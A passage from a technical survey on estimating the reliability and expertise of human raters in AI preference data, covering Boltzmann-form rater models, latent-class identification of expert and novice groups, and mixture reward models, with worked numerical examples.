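In the Boltzmann form, β and the difference in reward appear only as a product. A rater with β = 0.5 comparing outputs two points apart picks the better one 73% of the time, as does a rater with β = 1 comparing outputs one point apart. Doubling every reward and halving every β therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, so here only the product is identified.

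Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention. After each round, they shift the rewards to average zero, divide them to give a root-mean-square of 1, and multiply every β by the same factor to keep the probabilities unchanged. This doesn't determine the sign, because reversing the signs of every reward and every β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. To determine the sign, an analyst has to assume, as in the Dawid–Skene model, that raters mostly prefer the better output.

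The convention is harmless for comparing raters within one fit, but it causes trouble when an analyst fits each month's pool separately and compares the results. If the second month's outputs are twice as spread out in quality, resetting their root-mean-square to 1 doubles every rater's β, so steady raters would seem to have become more expert. A general loss of reliability also looks the same as a batch of outputs that are closer in quality. Items that both months share would give the two fits a common scale.

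### The BoRaEM algorithm

BoRaEM, which Shejole and colleagues published in August 2026, estimates the rewards and every rater's β together. The shape of σ makes the likelihood awkward to maximize directly, so BoRaEM gives each comparison a hidden variable drawn from a Pólya–Gamma distribution. This turns the task into a series of weighted least-squares problems.

In the expectation step, each comparison gets a weight κ that depends on the current estimates. If x is β times the chosen output's lead in reward over the rejected one, then

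κ = tanh(x/2) / (2x)

This is 1/4 when x is near zero and falls as x moves away from zero in either direction. In the maximization step, the algorithm alternates between two exact calculations. With every β held fixed, the rewards follow from a set of linear equations. With the rewards held fixed, each rater's reliability is

β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²)

where d is the reward of the output the rater chose minus the reward of the one the rater rejected.

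For a rater who compared ten pairs, each two points apart in reward, and picked the better output eight times, the sum of d is 16 − 4 = 12. With the algorithm's starting value of β = 0.8, the weight κ is about 0.21 and the new β is 0.72. The next update gives 0.70, and β settles at 0.69, where the predicted accuracy, σ(2 × 0.69), equals the rater's actual accuracy of 80%. A rater who picked the better output five times out of ten would get a β of 0, and one who picked it twice would get −0.69.

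BoRaEM also adds a penalty that pulls each β towards zero, so that a few lucky choices don't make someone look like an expert. With the default setting, the rater in the example ends at 0.60 after ten comparisons and at about 0.68 after a hundred with the same success rate. The penalty therefore lowers the scores of newly hired experts until they have judged enough comparisons.

Shejole and colleagues tested the algorithm on two datasets with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two people in photographs was older, making about 250,000 comparisons. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, making about 12,000. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs that the fitted rewards put in the right order.

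| Method | Accuracy, faces | Accuracy, passages | Running time, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% | 0.9 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% | 138 s |
| HBTL (an earlier method for the Boltzmann form) | 79.2% | 69.5% | 83 s |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% | 6.6 s |

On the face data, modelling the raters barely helps. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over the earlier reliability models is speed.

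The differences grew when Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad raters to the face data. Some of these chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some reversed their answers. As their share rose from zero to 44%, plain Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy, while BoRaEM and the other Boltzmann-form methods lost the least. The test did not include a majority of bad raters, which would have been much harder.

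Estimating reliability can make results worse when data are scarce. In simulations with no reversed raters, plain Bradley–Terry did better than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT when comparisons were few. The smallest of these simulations had 2,000 comparisons from 500 raters, or four per rater, which is too few to learn much about a rater's reliability.

The theory behind BoRaEM is also narrower than the experiments. One theorem guarantees that each maximization step ends near its best solution, but only when all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Within that range, even a perfectly reliable rater would prefer the better output at most 55% of the time.

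### Two-way choices say little about the level of expertise

Another approach estimates reliability while training a language model, instead of cleaning the labels first. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, published in April, treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(rater gives label y) = β × P(model predicts y) + (1 − β) / K

Here K is the number of possible labels, and β ranges from 0 for a rater who always guesses to 1 for one who never guesses. Training adjusts the language model and every rater's β at the same time. The only information it needs about the raters is a code identifying each one. It works even when each item has a single label, so that agreement between raters can't be measured, because the language model learns what the raters' answers to similar items have in common.

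In one test, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three raters who gave the right answer 90%, 10% and 10% of the time. The table shows the β that REALM learned on five question-answering datasets. The last column gives the β that corresponds to 90% accuracy when counting lucky guesses.

| Dataset | Options | Learned β, 90% rater | Learned β, 10% raters | β matching 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
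| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.90 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.84 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.87 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.96 | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.87 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.98 | 0.20, 0.03 | 0.85 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.28 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.80 |

REALM ranks the good rater as the most reliable every time. In larger simulated pools of five or ten raters with graded accuracies, the rank correlation between true and learned reliability ranged from 0.82 to 1. But on PIQA, the only dataset with two answer options, REALM greatly underestimates the best rater's reliability.

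The reason is the same kind of product that makes the scale of β arbitrary. With two options, and with p as the model's probability for the first one, the mixture becomes

P(rater picks the first option) = 1/2 + β × (p − 1/2)

A careful rater and an uncertain model give the same result as a careless rater and a confident model. If a rater picks the first option 60% of the time, β could be 1 with p at 60%, or 0.2 with p at 100%. Guessing is also harder to detect with two options than with five, because a guesser is right half the time instead of a fifth of the time.

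This weakness applies directly to preference data, which consist mostly of two-way choices. An analyst can reasonably use such scores to decide which raters to trust more, but the scores are a poor basis for claims such as "experts are twice as reliable as novices", or for predicting how much a pool would improve if the expert share rose by ten points.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested REALM on real crowd labels. On comments that workers had marked as personal attacks or not, with one label per comment, REALM raised a mid-sized model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. They had chosen the workers who agreed most and least with the correct answers, which favours any method that separates good raters from bad. On a dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

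### Scoring users by their choices

The same equation appears in a method for judging the users of a chatbot. Companies sometimes show a user two replies and ask which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that users know their own questions well but have no reason to choose carefully, and that a company can't slip test questions into their conversations. They propose taking the two replies from different models, one known to be stronger. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ, then

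P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (μ − 1/2)

An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then scores each user. Because of the product, Cai and Li need to get μ from another source. In their main analysis, they assume μ is known and the same for everyone, and they suggest that engineers or language experts estimate it from a few dozen comparisons.

Suppose that μ is 74% and a user picks the stronger model 34 times out of 50, or 68% of the time. The user's estimated attentiveness is (0.68 − 0.5) / (0.74 − 0.5) = 0.75. But with only 50 choices, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which gives the attentiveness estimate a margin of more than 0.5. The user could be almost fully attentive or mostly guessing. A larger gap between the two models narrows this range.

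Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Attentive choices followed a reward model, and the rest were random. They trained one language model on the choices of the 80% of users with the highest scores and another on everyone's choices. Filtering raised the win rate over the untrained model from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in the weakest. When both replies came from the same model, μ was 50%, the scores were useless, and filtering gained nothing. These results show that the method can find users who choose at random, but not what would happen to someone who carefully and consistently preferred the weaker model's style, because no simulated user had different tastes.

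### Correcting how raters use a scale

Where raters give marks instead of choosing between outputs, they also differ in severity and in how much of the scale they use. PEBS, a method from June 2026, corrects for both. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each rater's mark as a straight-line function of the score from a shared reward model:

mark = slope × reward-model score + offset + noise

The offset captures severity. The slope shows how many points the rater adds for each extra point of reward. Fitting a separate line to each rater works badly for people with few ratings, so PEBS moves each rater's slope and offset part of the way towards the average for the pool. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

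weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose that raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and single marks have a noise of 20 points. After four ratings, V is 400 / 4 = 100 and the weight is one half, so a rater who appears 20 points too strict gets a correction of 10 points. After 36 ratings, the weight is 0.9 and the correction is 18 points.

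Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 participants in PRISM, who marked chatbot replies from 0 to 100. A single line for everyone predicted held-out marks with a typical error of 25.5 points. Separate lines for each participant reduced the error to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the single line. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, so most of the benefit came from adjusting for severity. The 8.6% gain fell only to 7.6% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and predicted later ones.

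PEBS doesn't make the reward model better at picking the preferred output. Its correction is a line with a positive slope, which keeps outputs in the same order, so accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without it. On MultiPref, where raters give ordered preferences instead of marks, the gain in predicting ratings was only 0.5%. A rater's offset also isn't evidence of expertise, since a strict expert and a strict novice can have the same offset.

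With about three ratings per person, PEBS predicted marks less accurately than the single line did, and it needed five to do better. Even with all the data, it made predictions worse for 28% of participants. Raters with unusual views and few ratings lose the most, because PEBS moves their estimates furthest towards the average. In a pool of mostly novices, that average mainly reflects the novices, so newly hired experts would start out with a correction that suits novices.

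Because raters in PRISM don't score the same conversations, the reward model's scores are the only common basis for comparing raters. If one person's conversations went badly in ways those scores don't reflect, that person will look strict.

### When the majority shares a mistake

All the methods for separating good raters from bad ones rely on some common standard, and most take it from the raters themselves. Even crowdworkers who never meet, and so can't copy each other's answers, can share a habit. Suppose two novices judge answers by how polished they sound, and each picks the more polished of two answers 90% of the time. If that answer is also the more accurate one 60% of the time, each novice is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. An expert judges the same pairs on accuracy and is right 90% of the time.

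The novices now agree with each other on 82% of the pairs, and the expert agrees with each of them on about 56%. Putting these rates into the equation for independent raters gives an accuracy of 90% for the novices and 58% for the expert, which is the wrong way round. The Dawid–Skene model infers a hidden label that explains the answers very well, but that label is "more polished". When the expert disagrees with both novices, the model estimates a 2% chance that the expert is right, while the true figure is 86%. Collecting more pairs would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

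If the developer replaces one of the novices with a second expert who errs independently, the first expert's estimated reliability rises from 58% to 90%, and the remaining novice's falls from 90% to 58%. The second expert also gets 90%. Neither the first expert nor the novice has changed how they judge, but an analyst who tracked these estimates during a hiring drive could easily conclude that experts were getting better and novices worse.

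The estimated true scores depend on how strongly each group agrees internally, as well as on its size. If a model allowed only one true score per summary and were fitted to both SummEval panels together, its estimates could well follow the crowd's standard.

A single β can't describe the novices in this example, because they are consistent but wrong. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses β to measure how deliberately a rater chooses and λ to measure how well the rater knows the true reward. In its model, each rater works from a personal version of the reward, which differs from the true one by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ. The polish-loving novices have a high β and a low λ. But the novices' comparisons can't distinguish an error they share from the true reward, so adding λ to the model doesn't reveal which group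 has the higher λ. Models that infer groups can at least allow for more than one standard.

Attentiveness scores have the same weakness. If the developer in the running example assumes the new model is stronger and sets μ at the novices' 65%, the experts' 45% gives them a negative attentiveness, which the method can only record as zero. Suppose experts make up a fifth of the users and everyone has a long record. Keeping the 80% of users with the highest scores would then remove every expert and raise the new model's win rate from 61% to 65%. If experts set μ at 45% instead, the novices would look inattentive.

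Ghiasvand and colleagues show that the classical Dawid–Skene method can fail badly when most raters are wrong. Three simulated raters, with accuracies of 90%, 10% and 10%, labeled every question in OpenBookQA. A language model trained on the Dawid–Skene labels answered 19% of the test questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on majority-vote labels scored 43%, and one trained with REALM scored 57%. The two bad raters did worse than chance, so this test is harsher than one with ordinary novices.

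REALM probably withstood the bad labels because the language model could already answer many of the questions correctly. On PIQA, only 37% of the labels from this mix of raters were correct, so a model that fitted them faithfully should have learned the wrong answers. REALM still reached 66% with a mid-sized model. When Ghiasvand and colleagues made the rater scores adapt more slowly, accuracy fell to 41%, which suggests that the bad labels had overwritten the model's prior knowledge before the method could discount them. Such knowledge is useful for facts but would help less against raters' preference for polish, because the language model may have picked up the same preference from similar people.

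A small answer key is a more dependable safeguard. On 20 questions with known answers, each novice in the polish example would typically get 11 or 12 right, whereas a rater who was truly 90% accurate would get 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Someone still has to write the answers, which for questions of taste means choosing a standard in advance.

### Reliability that depends on the subject

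Using a single score per rater also assumes that people are equally reliable on everything. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, were early to question this for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their version of the Boltzmann form, β depends on the two items being compared, so each rater's β is high in their speciality and falls off outside it.

Software agents learned two simulated control tasks using feedback from four artificial teachers with different specialities. On a walking task, choosing a teacher at random for each comparison gave an average final score of 259, and choosing the teacher with the highest β gave 890. On a pole-balancing task, the scores were 396 and 756, though these varied a lot between the five runs. The program was given each teacher's true β, which no developer would know for real people, so the results show how much choosing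 teachers by β could improve scores, but not how to achieve that improvement in practice.

In a changing pool, a rater's average score can be misleading because it depends on the prompts they rate. A physicist might have a β of 0.9 on physics questions and 0.3 on medical ones. If their work goes from 80% physics and 20% medicine to the reverse, their average β falls from 0.78 to 0.42. A dashboard with one score per rater would show a sharp decline, even though the physicist is as good at physics as ever.

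One version of REALM gives each rater a separate β for each subject. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it with three simulated raters, each reliable on one of three question sets and poor on the other two. The largest model they tested scored 61%, compared with 55% for ordinary training on the same labels. This version requires each question to be labeled by subject, and it has fewer judgments from which to estimate each β. A rater with 50 judgments spread evenly across five subjects has only ten in each, and a novice could easily get eight of those ten right by luck.

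## Finding expert and novice groups when raters are unlabelled

Many pipelines give each rater a code but don't record their credentials. An analyst can assume that these raters belong to groups with different standards and infer the groups from their answers, instead of scoring everyone against a single standard. Statisticians call such an unrecorded group a latent class. If each rater answers at least two shared items and the mix changes between pools, a latent-class model can estimate how large the groups are and how much they differ, but it can't identify which group is the expert one.

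### A model with hidden groups

In a latent-class model of raters, every rater belongs to one hidden group. Each group has its own probability of giving each answer to each item or, in more complex versions, its own reward function. The same groups can appear in different proportions in each pool of raters. The hidden labels belong to the raters, whereas in the Dawid–Skene model they belong to the items.

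In the running example, experts make up 20% of the spring pool and 70% of the autumn pool. Suppose that everyone answers the same number of items. Every rater in both pools chooses between outputs A and B on two anchor items, one about chest pain and the other about a drug dose. The developer repeats anchor items unchanged to make pools comparable.

| Group | Picks A on chest pain | Picks A on dosage |
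|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 80% |
| Novices | 50% | 40% |

The analyst sees none of these percentages, only the answers and the pool each rater belongs to. Expectation–maximization, the alternating procedure behind Dawid–Skene, works here too:

1. Guess the expert share of each pool and the answer rates of each group. The two groups must start out different, because the procedure can never separate identical ones.
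2. Compute each rater's membership, the probability that the rater is an expert given the current guesses (the expectation step).
3. Set each pool's expert share to the average membership of its raters. Set each group's answer rate on an item to the fraction of raters in both pools who picked A, with each rater weighted by membership in that group (the maximization step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

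The membership formula is Bayes' theorem:

membership = share × P(answers if expert) / [share × P(answers if expert) + (1 − share) × P(answers if novice)]

If a spring rater picks A on both items, the probability that the rater is an expert is (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.144 / 0.304, or 47%. In the autumn, when experts are more common, the same answers give a probability of 89%.

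| Chest pain, dosage | Membership, spring | Membership, autumn |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 47% | 89% |
| A, B | 13% | 58% |
| B, A | 9% | 48% |
| B, B | 2% | 13% |

Two answers are too few to classify an individual. No spring rater has more than a 50% chance of being an expert, so an analyst who put everyone in their more likely group would report an expert share of zero in the spring and 78% in the autumn. Averaging the membership probabilities gives the correct 20% and 70%. More items make it easier to classify individuals. A spring rater who picked A on nine out of ten items like the chest-pain one would have a 91% chance of being an expert.

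### Why one answer per rater is not enough

Suppose each rater answers only the chest-pain item, and 58% of the pool picks A in the spring and 78% in the autumn. Under the composition identity, the rise of 0.20 equals the change in expert share times the group gap, but many pairs of numbers have that product. The expert share may have risen by 50 percentage points with a gap of 0.4, as it did here, or from 60% to 85% with a gap of 0.8, if experts pick A 90% of the time and novices 10%. Both cases give exactly 58% and 78%, so collecting more raters would not distinguish them.

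A second answer from the same raters adds a new kind of evidence. Within each group, assume that a rater's answer on chest pain gives no information about the answer on dosage. Across the whole pool, the answers still go together, because someone who picks A on chest pain is more likely to be an expert and therefore more likely to pick A on dosage. The covariance, which is the fraction of raters who pick A on both items minus the product of the two items' averages, measures this:

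covariance = share × (1 − share) × gap on chest pain × gap on dosage

In the spring it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0256. If everyone belonged to one group, it would be zero.

One pool with two answers per rater is still ambiguous. If half of the spring raters were experts, with rates of 74% and 64%, and novices had rates of 42% and 32%, the averages would again be 58% and 48% and the covariance 0.0256. The autumn pool rules this out because its average rate of picking A is 78%, and no mix of groups with rates of 74% and 42% can average more than 74%.

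### Two pools, two items and six unknowns

Medical statisticians have solved an equivalent problem. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to measure the accuracy of two tests for a disease without knowing for certain who has it. The method is to give both tests to everyone in two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the disease.

Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a Missouri sanatorium study. From the test results alone, they estimated that 2.7% of the first population and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of infected people and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients in the sanatorium study with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

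In the adapted argument, raters replace patients, membership in the expert group replaces the disease, two anchor items replace the two tests, and two pools of raters replace the two populations. The six unknowns are the expert share in each pool and each group's answer rate on each item. Each pool has four possible answer patterns whose frequencies add up to one, so it supplies three free observations, and two pools supply six. A pool's three free frequencies hold the same information as its two item averages and the covariance between the items.

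| Observation | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Average on chest pain | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Average on dosage | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Covariance | 0.0256 | 0.0336 |

Let s be the spring expert share, t the autumn share, and Δ the difference t − s. Each average rises by Δ times the gap on that item, so multiplying the two rises gives

Δ² × gap on chest pain × gap on dosage = 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

Dividing each covariance by 0.04 cancels both gaps:

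s(1 − s) / Δ² = 0.0256 / 0.04 = 0.64

t(1 − t) / Δ² = 0.0336 / 0.04 = 0.84

Subtracting the spring equation from the autumn one gives (1 − s − t) / Δ = 0.20, so s + t = 1 − 0.2Δ. Since t − s = Δ, it follows that s = 0.5 − 0.6Δ. Putting this back into the spring equation gives

0.25 − 0.36Δ² = 0.64Δ²

so Δ² = 0.25, and Δ is either 0.5 or −0.5.

With Δ = 0.5, the shares are 20% and 70%. Each gap is 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the answer rates are 0.9 and 0.8 for one group and 0.5 and 0.4 for the other, which is correct. With Δ = −0.5, the shares are 80% and 30% and the two groups' rates are swapped, so this is the same solution with the group names reversed.

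Hui and Walter also give a general count for any number of tests and populations. In terms of raters, with S standing for the number of pools:

| Shared items per rater | Free observations per pool | Unknowns in total | Fewest pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 + S | No number is enough |
| 2 | 3 | 4 + S | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 + S | 1 |

With three shared items, an analyst can therefore separate the groups even if the mix doesn't change. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves a related result for a single pool in which each rater's answers are repeated draws from the same distribution, as if all the questions were interchangeable. In that setting, 2m − 1 answers per rater are always enough to separate m groups, but 2m − 2 are sometimes too few. A developer would therefore need three answers per rater for two groups, and five if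 they suspect a third group, such as people who click carelessly.

*Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) reports that two answers per rater are enough if the groups meet a strict condition called joint irreducibility. With two groups and only two possible answers, A and B, the condition holds only if one group always picks A and the other always picks B.

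### When the shares can be trusted

The worked case uses exact frequencies, but real pools have sampling error. With 1,000 raters in each pool, each estimated share has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 percentage points. If experts had risen only from 20% to 30% of the pool, the margin on the spring share would be nearly 50 points, making the estimate useless. If the mix hadn't changed, the autumn pool would repeat the spring's three observations.

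This problem arose in *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis in African livestock. The researchers had planned to treat slaughterhouse and live animals as two populations, but the disease turned out to be similarly common in both, so they merged the populations and relied more on prior knowledge of the tests.

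Each group's rates must also stay the same across pools, so that only the groups' shares differ. Suppose that between spring and autumn the developer trains its novices, whose rates rise from 50% and 40% to 60% and 50%. The true expert shares are still 20% and 70%, but the equations now give 23% and 84%, so part of the training's effect looks like extra hiring of experts. A shorter time limit per task could cause similar errors, as could a new batch of experts from a different profession.

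A model with six unknowns can usually fit six observations perfectly whether or not its assumptions hold, so the analyst can't use the fit to check them. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024), which applies the Hui–Walter equations to machine-learning classifiers, suggests checking for independent errors with a goodness-of-fit test. That test needs more observations than unknowns, which two items and two pools don't provide. The few warning signs available include impossible answers, such as a negative share, and the paper notes that the equations sometimes have no usable solution at all. Another warning sign is a negative covariance when both averages have risen, which no stable pair of groups can produce.

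A third anchor item gives a better check, because two pools then supply 14 observations for eight unknowns. A poor fit suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show which assumption failed. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, a study of a cattle infection in New Zealand, cites a description of Hui–Walter models as "weakly identifiable", meaning that their results can be very sensitive to their assumptions.

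### When a rater's answers go together for other reasons

The equations attribute all of the covariance between the two anchor items to the mixing of groups. But choices within the novice group will also covary if output A is the longer answer on both items, because novices who like long answers will tend to pick A twice and those who like short ones will tend to pick B twice.

Even a weak link of this kind distorts the estimates. If the covariance within each group were 0.02, equal to a correlation of about 0.08 among novices and 0.17 among experts, the analyst would estimate the shares at 26% and 66% and the gap at 0.49 instead of 0.40. With a stronger link, a pool of only novices could look like two groups. The same would happen if there were no groups and raters varied smoothly from lenient to strict.

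Without the independence assumption, an analyst may only be able to narrow a test's accuracy to a range. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calculates this range for a new test compared with a reference test of known accuracy. In one example, the reference test is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people. Each test is positive for half of the people, and the two tests agree on 90% of them. If the tests err independently, the new test must be perfect. Without that assumption, it may detect anywhere from 80% to 100% of sick people.

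Economists call this partial identification, because the data rule out some values but don't determine a single one. Obradović considers a further assumption that can narrow the range, a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to make the same error as to be right. If this holds for both sick and healthy people, the range narrows to 80–90%. In this example, assuming independence would have given the most favourable value in the original range.

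The same arithmetic applies to raters, with a screening quiz in place of the reference test. Suppose 90% of experts pass the quiz and 90% of novices fail it. Half of all raters pass, half pick A on an anchor item, and the two results agree for 90% of raters, meaning that they either pass and pick A or fail and don't. The experts' rate of picking A could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Obradović's method requires knowing the quiz's accuracy at least approximately, and an analyst with no labelled raters doesn't know it.

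A model can allow for dependence, but the data may not show which kind to use. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) cites earlier work by Albert and Dodd in which models with different kinds of dependence fitted equally well but gave different accuracies. Yet in the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence produced biased estimates and unreliable error margins, though it did much less harm than treating an imperfect test as the truth. For rater pools, that is an argument for using a flawed latent-class model rather than assuming that everyone with a credential judges correctly.

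Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example fits this poorly, because both tuberculosis tests rely on the body's reaction to the same substance. A developer can choose two anchor items on different subjects, with A longer in one and shorter in the other, so that the same distraction is less likely to affect both.

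### Which group is the expert one

The equations fit the data equally well whether experts went from 20% to 70% of the pool or from 80% to 30%. Hui and Walter choose between their two solutions by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. With raters, the developer can choose by using an item whose correct answer is already known. For example, the group that picks A on the chest pain item 90% of the time is the more accurate group if A is correct, and the less accurate one if A is a confident falsehood.

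Other evidence from outside the model can help identify the expert group. A developer that hired specialists over the summer can guess that the growing group is the expert one. Verified credentials for a few dozen raters would also work, if most of those raters fall into one group. Group size is unreliable, because experts are the smaller group in the spring and the larger one in the autumn.

It is also possible that neither group is expert. The model finds the split that best explains which answers go together, and that split could be by native language, country or a taste for long answers. If a summer hiring drive brought in both more doctors and more people from one country, the estimated shares would change at the expected time whether the model had split raters by expertise or by country. In SummEval, crowdworkers agreed closely with one another on something other than the quality the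 experts saw, so two groups found without labels could well have differed in that unknown respect. Labelling the groups therefore requires items whose answers should depend on knowledge rather than taste.

### Hidden groups with their own reward functions

Answer rates on two anchor items are little help in predicting how each group would judge other outputs. To predict that, an analyst needs a reward function for each group. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) propose EM-DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that needs no separate reward model.

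EM-DPO starts with several copies of a language model, one for each hidden group. In the expectation step, it estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, based on the current estimate of each group's share of raters and how well each copy predicts that rater's choices. In the maximization step, it sets each group's share to the average of these probabilities across raters and trains each copy on all the comparisons, giving more weight to raters who are more likely to belong to that copy's group. The method assumes that a rater's group doesn't affect which prompts the rater sees, which is false if a developer sends medical prompts to doctors.

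Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that one two-way choice per rater isn't enough to identify the groups, even with unlimited raters. If half of the raters want long answers and the other half want short ones just as strongly, every comparison splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about length. Asking each rater to pick from a short, a medium and a long answer can distinguish these cases. If raters who like length prefer each step up in length 88% of the time, and the others prefer each step down equally often, the medium answer will get only about 12% of the choices. It would get a third if nobody cared about length.

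The positive result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, requires a third option and also assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow a Bradley–Terry-style formula, and that the answers on offer vary enough. Without a formula linking choices on different items, single three-way answers would still not separate the share from the gap. The other remedy is to collect many varied two-way choices from each rater, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

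Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, each with one of three personalities. Each user made one choice among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the personalities were exact opposites. The table shows how often the best trained model for each personality predicted its choices.

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
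| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models with the true groups known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices improved results for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results were still far below those achieved with the true labels. Part of the gain may come from the extra information in a three-way choice, since each user made one choice in either case.

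A second test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate users who answered 32 questions each. EM-DPO predicted answers better than a single model did for Britain (by 2.9 percentage points) and Pakistan (by 1.3), but slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. The groups in both tests differed in taste or opinion rather than knowledge, so the results don't show whether EM-DPO would find experts.

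### What a single reward function loses

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when groups of raters have different reward functions, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data or model capacity can remove. For example, if half of the raters pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, the best single prediction is 50%, which matches the overall average but is far from either group's rate. Its cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error, is 0.69, compared with 0.33 when each rater's group is known. The minimum error in the theorem rises as the groups' scores move apart and as the smallest group gets larger.

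MiCRo replaces the single reward function with several and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. Shen and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer2, where each response has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They converted the scores for each criterion into pairwise comparisons and pooled them all. They did the same with RPR, a dataset with criteria such as scientific rigour and humour, so the hidden groups in both datasets were judging criteria rather than groups of people.

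MiCRo predicted 82% of the choices on RPR after training on 50 further examples per criterion, each labelled with the criterion that applied. A single reward function predicted 66%. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 78% and 76%, and MiCRo did worse on complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2's criteria overlap a good deal, which may explain the smaller gain.

MiCRo treats each comparison as a separate draw from the hidden groups and doesn't use rater codes. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that this kind of data is ambiguous. MiCRo's weights vary with the prompt, which may be why its reward functions can specialize. But this also means that MiCRo, as published, would not detect a change in who was rating the same prompts.

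*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying a changing pool of raters. Its name refers to "mixture of experts", a standard term for a model with several specialized parts, so its four "experts" are pieces of software. Each expert scores clips of simulated robots, and the model weights the experts based on the clip, with no information about who rated it.

Robots trained with PrefMoE on labels from 100 crowdworkers averaged a score of 84.3 across six walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same model with only one part. Yuan and colleagues then varied the number of crowdworkers from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The two models did about equally well with 10 crowdworkers, but as more were added, the one-part model got much worse and PrefMoE hardly changed.

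Yuan and colleagues conclude that the parts capture different raters' criteria. Their results fit that explanation, but they didn't check whether any part matched any set of raters. When they reversed labels at random, PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points for every additional 10% of labels reversed, while the one-part model lost 6.8. Random reversals contain no groups to find, so at least some of PrefMoE's advantage must have another source. Yuan and colleagues' results table shows PrefMoE ahead by 65.1 to 60.4 on a medium-sized maze, although they say the one-part model narrowly won there and cite this as evidence that PrefMoE gains little where raters agree.

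A direct test would hide the credentials of real experts and novices, fit two groups, and check whether they matched the real ones. None of these experiments included such a test. MultiPref is an obvious candidate because it records which raters were experts, but its experts and non-experts differ by only about 3.5 percentage points in how often they choose the longer response. With a gap of that size on each of two anchor items, the covariance would be at most 0.0003, and distinguishing it from chance would take around two million raters. An analyst would need many answers from each rater to find groups that similar.

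## Using changes in the mix as a natural experiment

Some developers know what fraction of each pool came from experts, perhaps from a vendor's invoices, but can't link votes to raters. They can't use a latent-class model, which requires several answers linked to each person, but they can still compare whole pools. If the new model's win rate falls whenever the expert share rises, experts probably like it less than novices do. Whether that inference is safe depends on why the share changed.

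### The slope is the group gap

Rearranging the composition identity gives the equation of a straight line:

pool average = novice average + group gap × expert share

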